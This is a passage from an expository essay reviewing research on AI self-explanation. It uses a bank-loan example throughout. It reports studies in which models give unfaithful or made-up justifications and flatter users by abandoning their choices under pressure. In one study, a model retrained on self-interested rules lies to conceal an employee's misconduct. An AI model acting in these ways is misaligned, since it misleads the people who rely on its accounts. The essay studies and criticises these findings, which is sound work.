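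It is less clear how a bank could use this. Plunkett and colleagues could train models to report their weights accurately because they had chosen those weights, but nobody chose the weights in the bank's model. The bank could estimate them from thousands of the model's decisions and train the model to report the estimates, but then it could give the baker the estimates directly. Self-reports would be more useful for decisions too varied to reduce to five weights, but those reports are also harder to check.

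Training may eventually let models describe more than weights. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* examines whether models can learn to describe their internal representations and mechanisms. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) summarises the encouraging result that training a model to explain itself takes significantly less data than training another model to explain it. We would expect this if a model already has some access to its own workings, which another model has to learn about from scratch.

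### Access or a good guess

An accurate report doesn't by itself show that a model has this kind of access. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their word choices are. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that a different model can identify that temperature just as well by reading the sentence, because a high temperature makes the prose odd.

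*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found a similar lack of inside knowledge. The researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, Jack Lindsey tried to rule out guessing by changing a model's activations directly. He added the pattern of activations that represents some concept to a Claude model while it was working, and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". The text contained no clues to the concept. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the most effective strength, and false alarms were rare.

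Another of his experiments resembles the card trick with the photographs. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier internal state, and altering that state could make the account false.

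Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think the detection results have a simpler explanation. A model might detect only that something is unusual, without detecting that its activations have been altered. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed to detect injections in Lindsey's original design, often labelled these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

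The same paper cites Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models detect an anomaly but can't identify the concept. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they note that developers could probably train models to tell the two kinds of interference apart. They couldn't run their test on Lindsey's model, which only Anthropic can alter in this way.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable. It adopts Lindsey's four criteria for a genuinely introspective report. The report must be accurate and grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state changed. The state must influence the report within the model, not through text the model has already written. The report must also come from a representation of the state rather than a direct translation of the state into words. The researchers altered a model's activations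 while keeping the visible text the same, and found that its reports changed accordingly.

The last two criteria matter much less than the first two to someone who wants to know why a bank refused her. An accurate account would serve her just as well if the model had got it by rereading its own notes. Grounding matters most, because it separates a report that is right by luck from one that she could rely on in a different case. The comparison with outsiders matters for a similar reason. If another model could guess the same account from her file, the account gives no evidence about what happened inside the model that refused her.

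Even a grounded report can be wrong because of how the model is asked for it. *Don't Ask* (2026) studied questions that ask a model to rate its own state on a numerical scale. Altering the state changed the rating, but the question also disturbed the state, so the rating was an unreliable guide to the state before the question. The paper recommends against using such ratings as a measure unless researchers have shown that they track that earlier state.

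### Changing the reasons a model gives

Training and instructions can also change the kind of reasons a model offers. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) studied this with three fairly small models. They further trained one version of each model on a collection of everyday moral rules about fairness and cheating, drawn from sources such as Reddit. They trained a second version on self-interested opposites of these rules, which they had another model write.

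The models faced 100 dilemmas in which an AI assistant must either reveal or conceal something. In one, an employee called Dave has been using company computers to mine cryptocurrency. The original Llama model chose to reveal this, on the grounds that honesty is the best policy. The version trained on the opposite rules chose to tell colleagues that Dave was running a simulation, and explained that this would protect his privacy and reputation.

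Two researchers sorted a sample of the explanations by type, without knowing which version had produced them. The original Llama model cited rules and professional limits in 40% of cases and moral principles in another 40%. After it was trained on the opposite rules, 85% of its explanations appealed to self-interest. A second model, Pixtral, which often produced incoherent text, showed a similar but smaller change. A third, Qwen, still gave mainly moral reasons.

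Instructions had an even larger effect. When the researchers added a prompt that favoured honesty and fairness, every explanation in the Llama sample appealed to moral principle, including those from the version trained to be self-interested. With a prompt that had the opposite message, 85% of the original model's explanations were self-interested. These percentages are imprecise because the sample of 180 explanations included only 20 for each of the nine combinations of model and prompt, so 85% represents 17 explanations.

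Nguyen and colleagues argue that such explanations are useful evidence even if the model made them up afterwards. They say accountability has always involved judging the account someone offers, since nobody can inspect the process in a person's head. The explanations also revealed something about the training, because phrases such as "protect reputation" appeared in both the training material and the models' replies. An auditor who found the bank's model using such phrases would have good reason to examine what the bank had trained it on.

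This treats an explanation as evidence about the model in general, but the baker needs evidence about the decision in her own case. The study didn't compare the explanations with what had caused each decision, so we don't know whether they were true. A prompt can change the decision along with the explanation, in which case the new explanation could be as accurate as the old one. But a bank could also instruct its model to explain every refusal in terms of responsible lending, and the baker would have no way of knowing that the wording was the bank's.

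The self-interested versions were also very consistent. On a separate set of test cases, 63% of the retrained Llama model's responses broke the original rule but fitted the rule the model had stated. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a clear, coherent defence of a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one.

### Useful without being fully true

An explanation that leaves things out may still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that tests with planted hints can expose an unfaithful explanation only when the hint misleads the model, and that newer models are misled less and less often. They propose judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

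In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, and guesses what the first model will decide. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the predictor's mistakes that the explanation removes:

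$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

*A* is the predictor's accuracy. If it is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 divided by 0.20, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as health, income and whether an employee would leave. Every model's explanations helped predict its decisions, with gains between 11% and 37%. Some of the remaining error came from models sometimes deciding the same case differently, rather than from their explanations. For one model, whose explanations produced a gain of 36%, even a perfect predictor could have achieved only about 78%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with human readers as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues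 describe its findings as positive too.

Much of this benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had reached the same decision. The models' own explanations were better in every model family tested, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so an outsider's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Morris and colleagues' comparison of choosers with observers suggests that people have a bigger advantage over outsiders, though that experiment measured something different.

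Although explanations helped on average, between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The gain from explanations ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diagnosing diabetes. When the task was predicting income, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models mostly struggle to describe complicated judgements and aren't concealing prejudice.

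A regulator could use explanations of this quality to learn a lot about how the bank's model treats thousands of applicants. The baker has only one explanation, and she can't tell whether it is misleading. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance when the worst case matters.

The bank can reduce her risk by changing the factor named in the model's explanation and rerunning her file to test whether that factor affects the decision. Because the model may decide the same file differently each time, an employee would have to submit both versions many times and compare how often the model refuses each one.

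## Whether machine accounts are free of human cognitive bias

Rerunning the baker's file can show that the model's stated reason for refusing her had no effect on the decision, but it can't show how the model came to give that reason. When people misreport their reasons, psychologists look for causes such as vanity, habit or a wish to please. The superiority argument assumes that machines have none of these.

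That assumption combines three claims: that the decision is unbiased, that the account of it is unbiased, and that the account doesn't mislead the person who hears it. Suppose the bank's staff seldom lent to people east of the river, and software that learned from their decisions takes 0.20 off the score of anyone who lives there. The decision is biased, but if the bank tells the baker that her address lowered her score by 0.20, the account is accurate. She may still be misled, because a figure from a computer looks like a measurement of risk, and this one mostly reflects whom the staff used to turn down.

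A loan officer might make a fair decision and give a false account of it. He could refuse an applicant because she can't afford the repayments, then tell her that head office has tightened the rules, because that is easier to say to her face.

### What a machine could have picked up

The bank's scoring model gives the same breakdown to the baker, her lawyer and the bank's chairman. It has no reputation to protect and no fear of blame, so any self-serving account must come from the people who design the breakdown or write the letter. The decision can still be unfair, as it was for applicants east of the river.

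Language models learned from people's writing, which makes their accounts of their own decisions less trustworthy. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, explain that models learn which words tend to occur together. If male names appear near the word "philosopher" more often than female ones, a model asked to describe a philosopher will probably describe a man, even if no text claimed that women can't be philosophers. People's habits of reasoning leave similar traces in language, and presumably so do their habits of making excuses, apologising and replying to complaints. A model may therefore give a good imitation of a person saving face, even though it has no reputation to protect.

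The graders whose approval shapes a model's replies may also prefer a gracious, confident explanation to an awkward true one. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) mentions an early suggestion that optimising models for approval instead of truth could lead them to flatter people.

The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* that models, like people, have a less accessible system of thought beneath the one they can express publicly. If she is right, a model could deny a prejudice in its explanations and still act on it, like Smith's employer who professes egalitarian views.

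### Anchors, frames and doing nothing

Most experiments on bias in language models measure the models' decisions, not the accounts the models give of them. Many adapt tests that psychologists designed for people, such as tests of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision came in a plain version and in a version with a manipulation that shouldn't affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number. The models chose from a numbered scale, ten times per version, and Kraishan calculated a bias score:

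$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}$$

Here *μ_C* and *μ_T* are the average answers to the plain and manipulated versions, and *n* is the number of options. *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that the score is positive when the answer shifts in the same direction as it does in people. If a high anchor raises the average answer from 4 to 6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.2.

Of the six biases, only anchoring clearly moved the models in the same direction as humans. For four of the others, all seven models leaned the opposite way, but with only five decisions per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. A reversal still counts as bias because the answer depends on something irrelevant.

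Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than counterparts that didn't, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. Telling models to restate every number in the question reduced anchoring on all five relevant decisions, but five decisions are too few to be sure this works. Other evidence on anchoring is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored despite instructions to ignore the number, and another in which reasoning models resisted anchors better in price negotiations.

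If the baker asks for £40,000, a model may anchor on that figure and move its estimate of what she can afford closer to it. The model could then explain its estimate entirely in terms of her takings and costs. Every fact in that explanation might be true, but it would omit the effect of the amount she asked for.

Studies of framing effects have produced conflicting results. In the classic test, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. People tend to choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and to gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used this scenario and three like it on models that answer without reasoning first.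 All six models chose the safe option less often when the wording described losses, with drops of 27 to 79 percentage points.

The researchers then let the models read up to four cards with more facts about the options. This cut GPT-4.1's gap from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 60 to 66. Since most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, they may have reduced GPT-4.1's gap partly by pushing it towards the safe option. A group of 198 students had a gap of 19 points when they read at most one card before deciding. But the students always saw the gain scenarios first and saw each topic in only one wording, so their gap isn't comparable with the models'.

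Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared models with people more closely by giving the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. Framing had little effect on reasoning models but affected conversational models considerably more than it affected people. Comparisons between related models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused this difference. Reasoning helped here but not in Kraishan's experiment, perhaps because a model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble but not of most management decisions.

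On some tasks, machines avoid an error that people make. If 70% of the cards in a deck are red, the best way to guess each card is to say "red" every time, but many people say it only about 70% of the time. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that every model tested chose the best strategy on a task of this kind, compared with 30% of people. People also tend to persist with a project because they have already spent money on it, while all but one of the models showed the opposite tendency. The models were meant to stand in for human participants, so these differences counted against them in that study, but at least the better guessing would be useful to a bank.

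The evidence on moral decisions is less encouraging. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When a harmful act would produce a better overall result, the models usually favoured doing nothing, a preference called omission bias, and did so more strongly than the people. A second study, with 490 people, found this bias again. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, a third study found it in models judging everyday dilemmas from Reddit, but not in people.

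It isn't obvious how developers should correct this bias. Dentella and colleagues point out that a self-driving car isn't neutral if it stays on course and hits three pedestrians instead of swerving into one. To remove the bias, developers would have to decide which outcome is better, and people disagree about that.

Models' decisions also depend on who is involved. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials of ethical dilemmas on nine models and found significant biases about protected characteristics in all of them. The biases differed between models. Open-source models showed stronger preferences for marginalised groups, so the biases weren't simply copies of familiar prejudices. The baker therefore can't assume that a model has the same prejudices as the loan officer it replaced.

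### An essay about Putin

People who write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the view they defended, especially if they think they chose to write it. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's beliefs. If a model changed its views in the same way, its account of a decision could become more favourable only because it had already defended it.

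In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for Vladimir Putin, against him, or about a statistical topic. They then told it to ignore the essay, draw on its broad knowledge and rate Putin on four seven-point scales. In 150 conversations, the ratings were much higher after favourable essays and much lower after hostile ones.

In a second study of 900 conversations, the researchers told the model which side to take in half of the essays. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The ratings that followed favourable and hostile essays were 3.2 standard deviations apart when the model was under orders and 4.2 apart when it seemed to have a choice. Both gaps are far larger than those found in experiments on people. Another model rated the quality of the essays, and differences in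 quality didn't explain the effect of choice.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, but in some conversations they supplied the essay themselves. The ratings shifted whether or not the model had written the essay. A person has no reason to feel dissonance about someone else's essay, so the researchers conclude that the model was only responding to the text in the conversation.

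This explains the basic shift well. It explains the effect of choice less well, because the critics didn't repeat the study that compared choices with orders. They suggest that the effect could be another case of a small change in wording surprisingly altering a model's output. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient, and offer new data against the critics' evidence.

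Earlier text in a conversation can bias a model's later judgement. Suppose a bank refuses a baker a loan and has a model write a letter defending the refusal. If the baker then asks in the same conversation whether the refusal was fair, the letter may influence the reply. A loan officer who has defended his decision may also hold to it more firmly afterwards, as Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests. The officer can't forget what he wrote, but the bank can give the model the baker's file in a new conversation without the letter.

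### Defending a choice somebody else made

The card trick with the photographs has a direct equivalent for language models. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) first tried it on 50 people who were choosing the better of two chatbot replies, a job that AI developers often pay for. Four times per person, the page that asked for their reasons showed the reply they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

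Wu then had 15 models choose between replies and explain their choices. In the next message, Wu congratulated each model on choosing the reply it had rejected and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models went along with this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had criticised one reply as vague and unhelpful, but praised it as clear and focused after the false congratulations.

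Most models did far better than the people, but they could reread both replies and their own explanation, while the people saw only the substituted reply. When Wu had the models state their initial choice without reasons, four of the 15 became significantly easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly all the false claims. The models' advantage over people may come from a reliable record rather than insight into themselves, but a reliable record is much of what proponents of the superiority argument promise.

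A false record of a model's earlier answer can strongly affect its next one. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then asked again, adding a note that falsely gave a different number as "your previous answer". Three older models, including GPT-4o, favored the planted answer over their original one in 80% to 100% of cases. In the five newer models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was between 12% and 42%.

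Much of the effect depended on the word "your". In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 81% of the time with that word and 13% without it. When models switched to the planted answer, Wang and Koch then gave them an argument for their original answer. Seven of the eight models still preferred the planted answer in 26% to 47% of these cases. Wang and Koch compare this to the way people stand by their commitments, but the second prompt repeated the false note, so the models may just have been responding to it again.

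Models also show some bias towards answers they actually gave. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that could see its own earlier answer tended to stick to it. When the researchers attributed the answer to a different model, seeing it made no significant difference. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models also rate an action more favourably when it is presented as their own. If a bank asks the model that refused the baker to review that refusal, the review may therefore be more lenient than another model's.

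Models can also come up with their reasons after making a choice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers let random sampling determine a model's choice, then asked the model to explain it. The explanations defended whichever choice had come up. But when the researchers had supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the model later gave that reason correctly. A bank could therefore have its model write down its reasons before deciding, though the tests with planted hints showed that those reasons might still be incomplete.

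### Agreeing with whoever asks

People often adjust their explanations to suit the listener. Models do this too, sometimes to an extreme degree. Wu also told models correctly which reply they had chosen, then pressed them to change their choice. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91.4%. Models that had corrected a false statement about their choice abandoned that same choice when someone objected to it.

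This makes leading questions risky. If the baker asks, "It was my postcode, wasn't it?", the model may agree because she seems to expect it. If a manager asks the same model to confirm that the refusal followed the bank's lending policy, it may agree again. The decision and the file would be the same in both conversations, and at least one person could be left with a false account.

With a machine, however, researchers can hide which side the listener is on. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged disputes between the user and someone else. The researchers showed each model the verdict of a copy of itself that saw the two sides labelled only "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and so couldn't tell which was the user's. The models mostly accepted the blinded verdict,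 which made their answers less flattering to the user.

The models deferred to their blinded copies more often when the verdict favoured the user. The GPT model did so 83% of the time when the verdict was favourable and 76% when it wasn't, and a Qwen model did so 94% and 89% of the time. The models also rarely consulted a blinded copy unprompted, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. A loan officer can't forget who the applicant is, but a model can be run without that information, so the bank would do better to run the blinded copy itself and show the baker that copy's answer.

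### A fluent confession

A model can also mislead people by seeming honest about its faults. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and several models confidently attributed it to an adult. Lee then gave the models the correct matches and asked them to explain how they had reached their own.

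Only four of 603 explanations blamed the text or the way Lee had set the task. That is less defensive than we expect people to be, though Lee didn't test any people, and some models had few mistakes to excuse. Lee identified blame by searching for set phrases, which could miss subtler excuses.

DeepSeek V4 seemed the most self-critical model. A form of the word "stereotype" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, usually, as far as Lee could tell, about its own reasoning. Yet it was the least accurate model in the basic version of the task. Only 23% of its matches were correct, compared with the third expected from random guessing, while its average stated confidence was 88%. Anyone who took its self-criticism as a sign of good judgement would therefore have trusted the wrong model. However, the model had no chance to learn from its self-criticism, because each conversation started afresh.

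For five of the six models, stated confidence was unrelated to whether a match was correct, or was higher when the match was wrong. OpenAI's models improved between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, going from 25% to 63% correct while their average confidence fell from 86% to 64%. Lee used only three texts on a single topic, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models misjudge writers in general.

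The listener can be biased too. Dentella and colleagues note that people tend to trust automated tools too much and to believe confident output even when it is wrong. They worry that efforts to remove bias from models will strengthen the mistaken idea that whatever remains is neutral. The baker might argue with a loan officer who told her her part of town was risky, but accept the same statement from software the bank advertises as unbiased.

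### Distortions that people don't have

Some influences on models have no obvious human equivalent. Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, though not GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the researchers phrased the question. People didn't show this tendency. A model with this bias might say no when a manager asks whether to approve the baker's loan and no again when he asks whether to refuse it, and it could then produce a sensible explanation for either answer.

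Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could also alter a model's moral judgements. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral views are untenable because the way the options were presented distorted the results. This is a reason for caution about any experiment that uses only one wording.

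Unlike a person's vanity, a model's apparent vanity can depend on which model it is told it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models sorting positive and negative words favoured themselves over their rivals. But when the researchers told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini instead. In three of four variations, it gave every positive word to Gemini and every negative word to GPT. A loan officer's pride can distort his account of a decision, but it doesn't transfer to a rival bank because someone tells him he works there.

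The claim that machines have no bias or pride to distort their reports is therefore nearly true of scorecards, even those that make biased decisions, but it isn't true of language models. Language models seldom make excuses, most detect when someone misstates a choice they have on record, and reframing a gamble has little effect on reasoning models. But they have inherited anchoring, a preference for inaction, and tendencies to stick to their own answers and to please people, although false claims about their past answers sway newer models less.

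Listeners may find the new distortions the hardest to allow for. The baker knows from experience that an employee may protect his employer, so she can discount what he tells her. She has no reason to suspect that a machine's answer depended on whether someone labelled the options with letters or numbers.

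## Whether a machine can justify what it did

Suppose engineers removed every distortion described so far. The bank's software keeps a full record of each decision, reports from it accurately and gives everyone the same account. The baker learns that living east of the river took 0.20 off her score and that she would otherwise have got the loan. She now knows what caused the refusal, but the record contains no reason why living there should count against her.

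The philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs thinks a machine can offer only a record of causes. When a person is asked "Why did you do that?", the reply has to relate the act to norms of conduct that both sides accept. Listing the inputs and internal states that produced the act is not enough. Heinrichs puts a dilemma to anyone who hopes that explainable AI will make machines answerable. Either the record of causes doesn't address the baker's question, or her question was really meant for people. In the second case the people would be answerable instead of the software, and they would have to tell her why they trained it on those loans, why they accepted its outputs during training, and why the bank lets it decide on applications.

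The second half of the dilemma needs qualifying. The bank's software learned from old loans to count an address east of the river against an applicant, and nobody at the bank chose that penalty. The engineers can defend their choice of training data and still have no reason to give for the penalty itself. But once they know about it, they must either remove it or keep it, and if they keep it, it is fair to ask them why. The baker needs a faithful record to know what to ask them to justify, although the record itself can't justify the penalty.

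Heinrichs also denies that software acts in the full sense. He thinks an action comes from wanting something and believing that the act will help to get it. When engineers describe their systems as having preferences or maximising rewards, they are using terms borrowed from scientists' simplified models of animals and people. Those models leave out much of what wanting involves, so a machine built on them needn't want anything. He concludes that the responsibility gap is an illusion that appears only when we treat software as enough of an agent to do wrong but not enough of one to answer for it.

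A language model is a harder case because it can write a justification. That justification, like one from the bank's staff, may be sound even if it played no part in the refusal. The model can answer for its own decision only if it acted on the consideration it cites, and it isn't obvious that a machine can act on considerations at all.

### Agents made of people

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some machines can justify what they did. He thinks this should seem less strange to us than it does, because we already deal with non-human agents, such as companies, courts and states, that pursue their own goals. He counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, has other states that set its goals, and can act on those goals based on what it represents. For example, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants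 some, and goes to get it. A self-driving car that detects a cyclist and slows down to avoid a collision fits the same pattern, so in this functional sense it has a reason for slowing down.

List's case for taking such talk literally comes from social science. Economists explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if we can't make sense of something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for thinking it is one. He suggests that an organised group is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

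Heinrichs could reply that the car's goal plays only part of the role that a desire plays in a person. List thinks that is enough for agency, and it is hard to settle the dispute by examining the car. But even if List is right, this would establish only intentional agency. He thinks moral agency also requires the ability to reason about what one ought to do. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) point out that toddlers and many animals meet his three conditions for intentional agency, yet we don't ask them to justify themselves.

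List uses the comparison with companies to argue that a machine might bear responsibility that no person bears. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the legal proceedings that followed held nobody responsible in proportion to the disaster. List thinks the company itself should have been held responsible. He says the same could be true of an AI system whose makers, owners and operators were all careful. Designing a system doesn't automatically make someone responsible for what it does, just as parents aren't normally responsible for what their adult children do.

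The comparison helps less with justification. If a bereaved family wrote to the ferry company, a director could read the letter, realise that the safety procedures were indefensible and persuade the board to admit it. The company can weigh a complaint because its members can. List himself notes that people make up a group agent, whereas they usually only design an AI system and set it going. A machine would therefore need its own ability to weigh a complaint.

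List wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

### Pride, regret and a broken phone

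Another way to tell whether a machine can answer for what it did is to ask which reactions to the machine make sense. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, starts from P. F. Strawson's distinction between excusing people and exempting them. If turbulence makes a passenger spill coffee on Liana, she excuses him because he meant no harm. We exempt small children because they aren't yet the kind of agent who can deserve blame. We may still punish them, but we do so to help them develop.

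Tollon thinks present AI systems are exempt too, and tests this against each of Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility. Disdain for someone's character is appropriate only if that person cares about things, and any values a machine embodies come from the people who designed and deployed it. Pride and regret are appropriate only when someone has made a judgement, and he argues that a machine makes none. Anger that seeks redress is appropriate only towards someone who could have taken other people's interests into account. Tollon admits that he might get angry if his phone crashed while he was ordering discounted running shoes. It would be reasonable to be frustrated at missing the offer, but absurd to take revenge on the phone.

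Of Tollon's arguments, the one about judgement matters most for answerability, and later developments have weakened it the most. He writes that AI can provide only technical explanations of its behaviour, not justifications, which people assess by standards from outside the system, such as the rule of law. But language models now produce justifications too. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the models' justifications for their choices appealed to honesty and fairness.

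His conclusion may still be defensible on other grounds. In the same experiments, changing the prompt was enough to switch most of one model's explanations from moral principle to self-interest. If a loan officer's principles depended on the instructions he was given, we would doubt that he had made a judgement at all. But the objection to the machine would then be that its explanations are unstable, and engineers might be able to fix that.

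Tollon accepts that a machine could give the simpler kind of answer Tigard describes. He says such an answer might satisfy a user psychologically without meeting the requirements for moral responsibility, and he worries that companies would use satisfying answers to gloss over ethical problems.

### A robot that repeats a secret

Kropf reaches a more favourable verdict on answerability, largely because he asks less of the one who answers. His framework for care robots has seven premises, given here in simpler words:

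- **P1.** An actor is answerable to the extent that others can justifiably demand an explanation of what it did and what came of it.
- **P2.** They can do so if the act or its outcome affects their interests.
- **P3.** They can also do so if there are other good reasons, such as preserving trust in a care home.
- **P4.** The explanation they demand concerns the actor's own reasons.
- **P5.** Giving those reasons is different from establishing how the actor contributed causally to the outcome.
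- **P6.** How far the actor is accountable, and so open to blame or praise, depends on the moral quality of the explanation.
- **P7.** The explanation may lead others not to hold the actor accountable at all.

Kropf doesn't present these as a proof. He concedes that P1 can look circular, since a justified demand both makes an actor answerable and shows that it is, but he thinks our practice of asking for reasons works this way.

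He then argues that an actor can be answerable without having acted intentionally, which removes one obvious obstacle to including robots. In his example, a robot bumps into a nurse called Ben, who knocks into a patient called Eva, and she spills hot coffee on herself. Eva didn't see the robot, so she can fairly ask Ben for an explanation even though he didn't intend the collision. Ben's reply that the robot pushed him should normally clear him of blame.

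In Kropf's main example, Carry, a care home resident, tells a group funny stories that Tom had confided to her. Tom feels betrayed, and he can ask her to explain. The next day, a robot that moderates the group's discussions reveals Tom's private information in much the same way. Kropf argues that Tom's interests have suffered just as much, so he can ask the robot too. The robot has no beliefs or intentions like Carry's, but its programming and training led it to do one thing and not another. Kropf calls these decision structures functional equivalents of reasons, and an explanation can report them.

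The robot still isn't accountable, because it can't feel remorse or meaningfully accept a sanction. Some philosophers argue that robots can't be answerable either, since they can't feel pain and punishing them is pointless. Kropf replies that this confuses answerability with accountability. Punishment belongs to accountability, and Tom can want an explanation without wanting to punish anyone.

That leaves the moral quality of the robot's explanation, which P6 makes crucial. Kropf requires the explanation to be sincere and to reflect moral standards that others could broadly accept. He thinks robots can meet the second requirement, because designers already build in constraints that separate giving a patient the right medication from harming him. Sincerity is harder, though a robot is sincere in a minimal sense if what it tells people reliably expresses the processes that guide its actions.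 Fuller sincerity requires the speaker to reflect and to be morally committed to what she says. Kropf thinks current robots can at best approximate the minimal kind.

Kropf suggests that the robot might say "I'm sorry Tom", and he counts this as an answer although it expresses no remorse. But if nothing in the robot corresponds to being sorry, the apology isn't sincere even in his minimal sense. A plain report that its software hadn't marked the story as private would be a better answer. Kropf also rules out conscious deception by robots, but a robot that runs on a language model could misreport its own processes without intending to deceive, as the tests with planted hints showed.

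People can also dispute the moral standards themselves. If Tom objects that a robot shouldn't repeat residents' stories even if no one has marked them as private, the robot can't just cite its rule. Someone has to consider whether he is right. Kropf warns against sending all such questions to the designers, because that would ignore the robot's own part in what happened. He has a point about the events of that evening, since the designers weren't in the room. But the designers and the care home's managers are much better placed than the robot to defend or change the rule.

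### Being held to a reason

Standing behind a reason also affects what a person does next. Uwe Peters builds on this in his reply to the claim that human decisions are as opaque as those of machines. He accepts that people often invent their reasons, but argues that someone who gives a reason not only describes her mind but also commits herself to thinking and acting accordingly. Other people criticise her if she doesn't, a process philosophers call mindshaping.

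In one of Peters's examples, a manager turns down a job applicant, citing lack of experience. If she soon after treats inexperience as irrelevant, her colleagues will accuse her of being inconsistent, rather than just conclude that it matters to her only sometimes. Since she knows this, she has a motive to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave, even if it wasn't her real reason the first time.

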